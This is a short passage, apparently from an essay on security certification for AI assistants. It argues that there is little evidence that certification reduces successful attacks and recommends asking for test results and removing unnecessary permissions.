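None of this shows whether certified companies suffer fewer successful attacks. A fair comparison would need similar companies with and without certification, tested by the same attackers, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. Until there is good evidence from such comparisons, a buyer who is shown a certificate should ask for the test results behind it. The company should start with requirements that change what the assistant can do, such as removing unnecessary permissions, and write the documentation as it goes.
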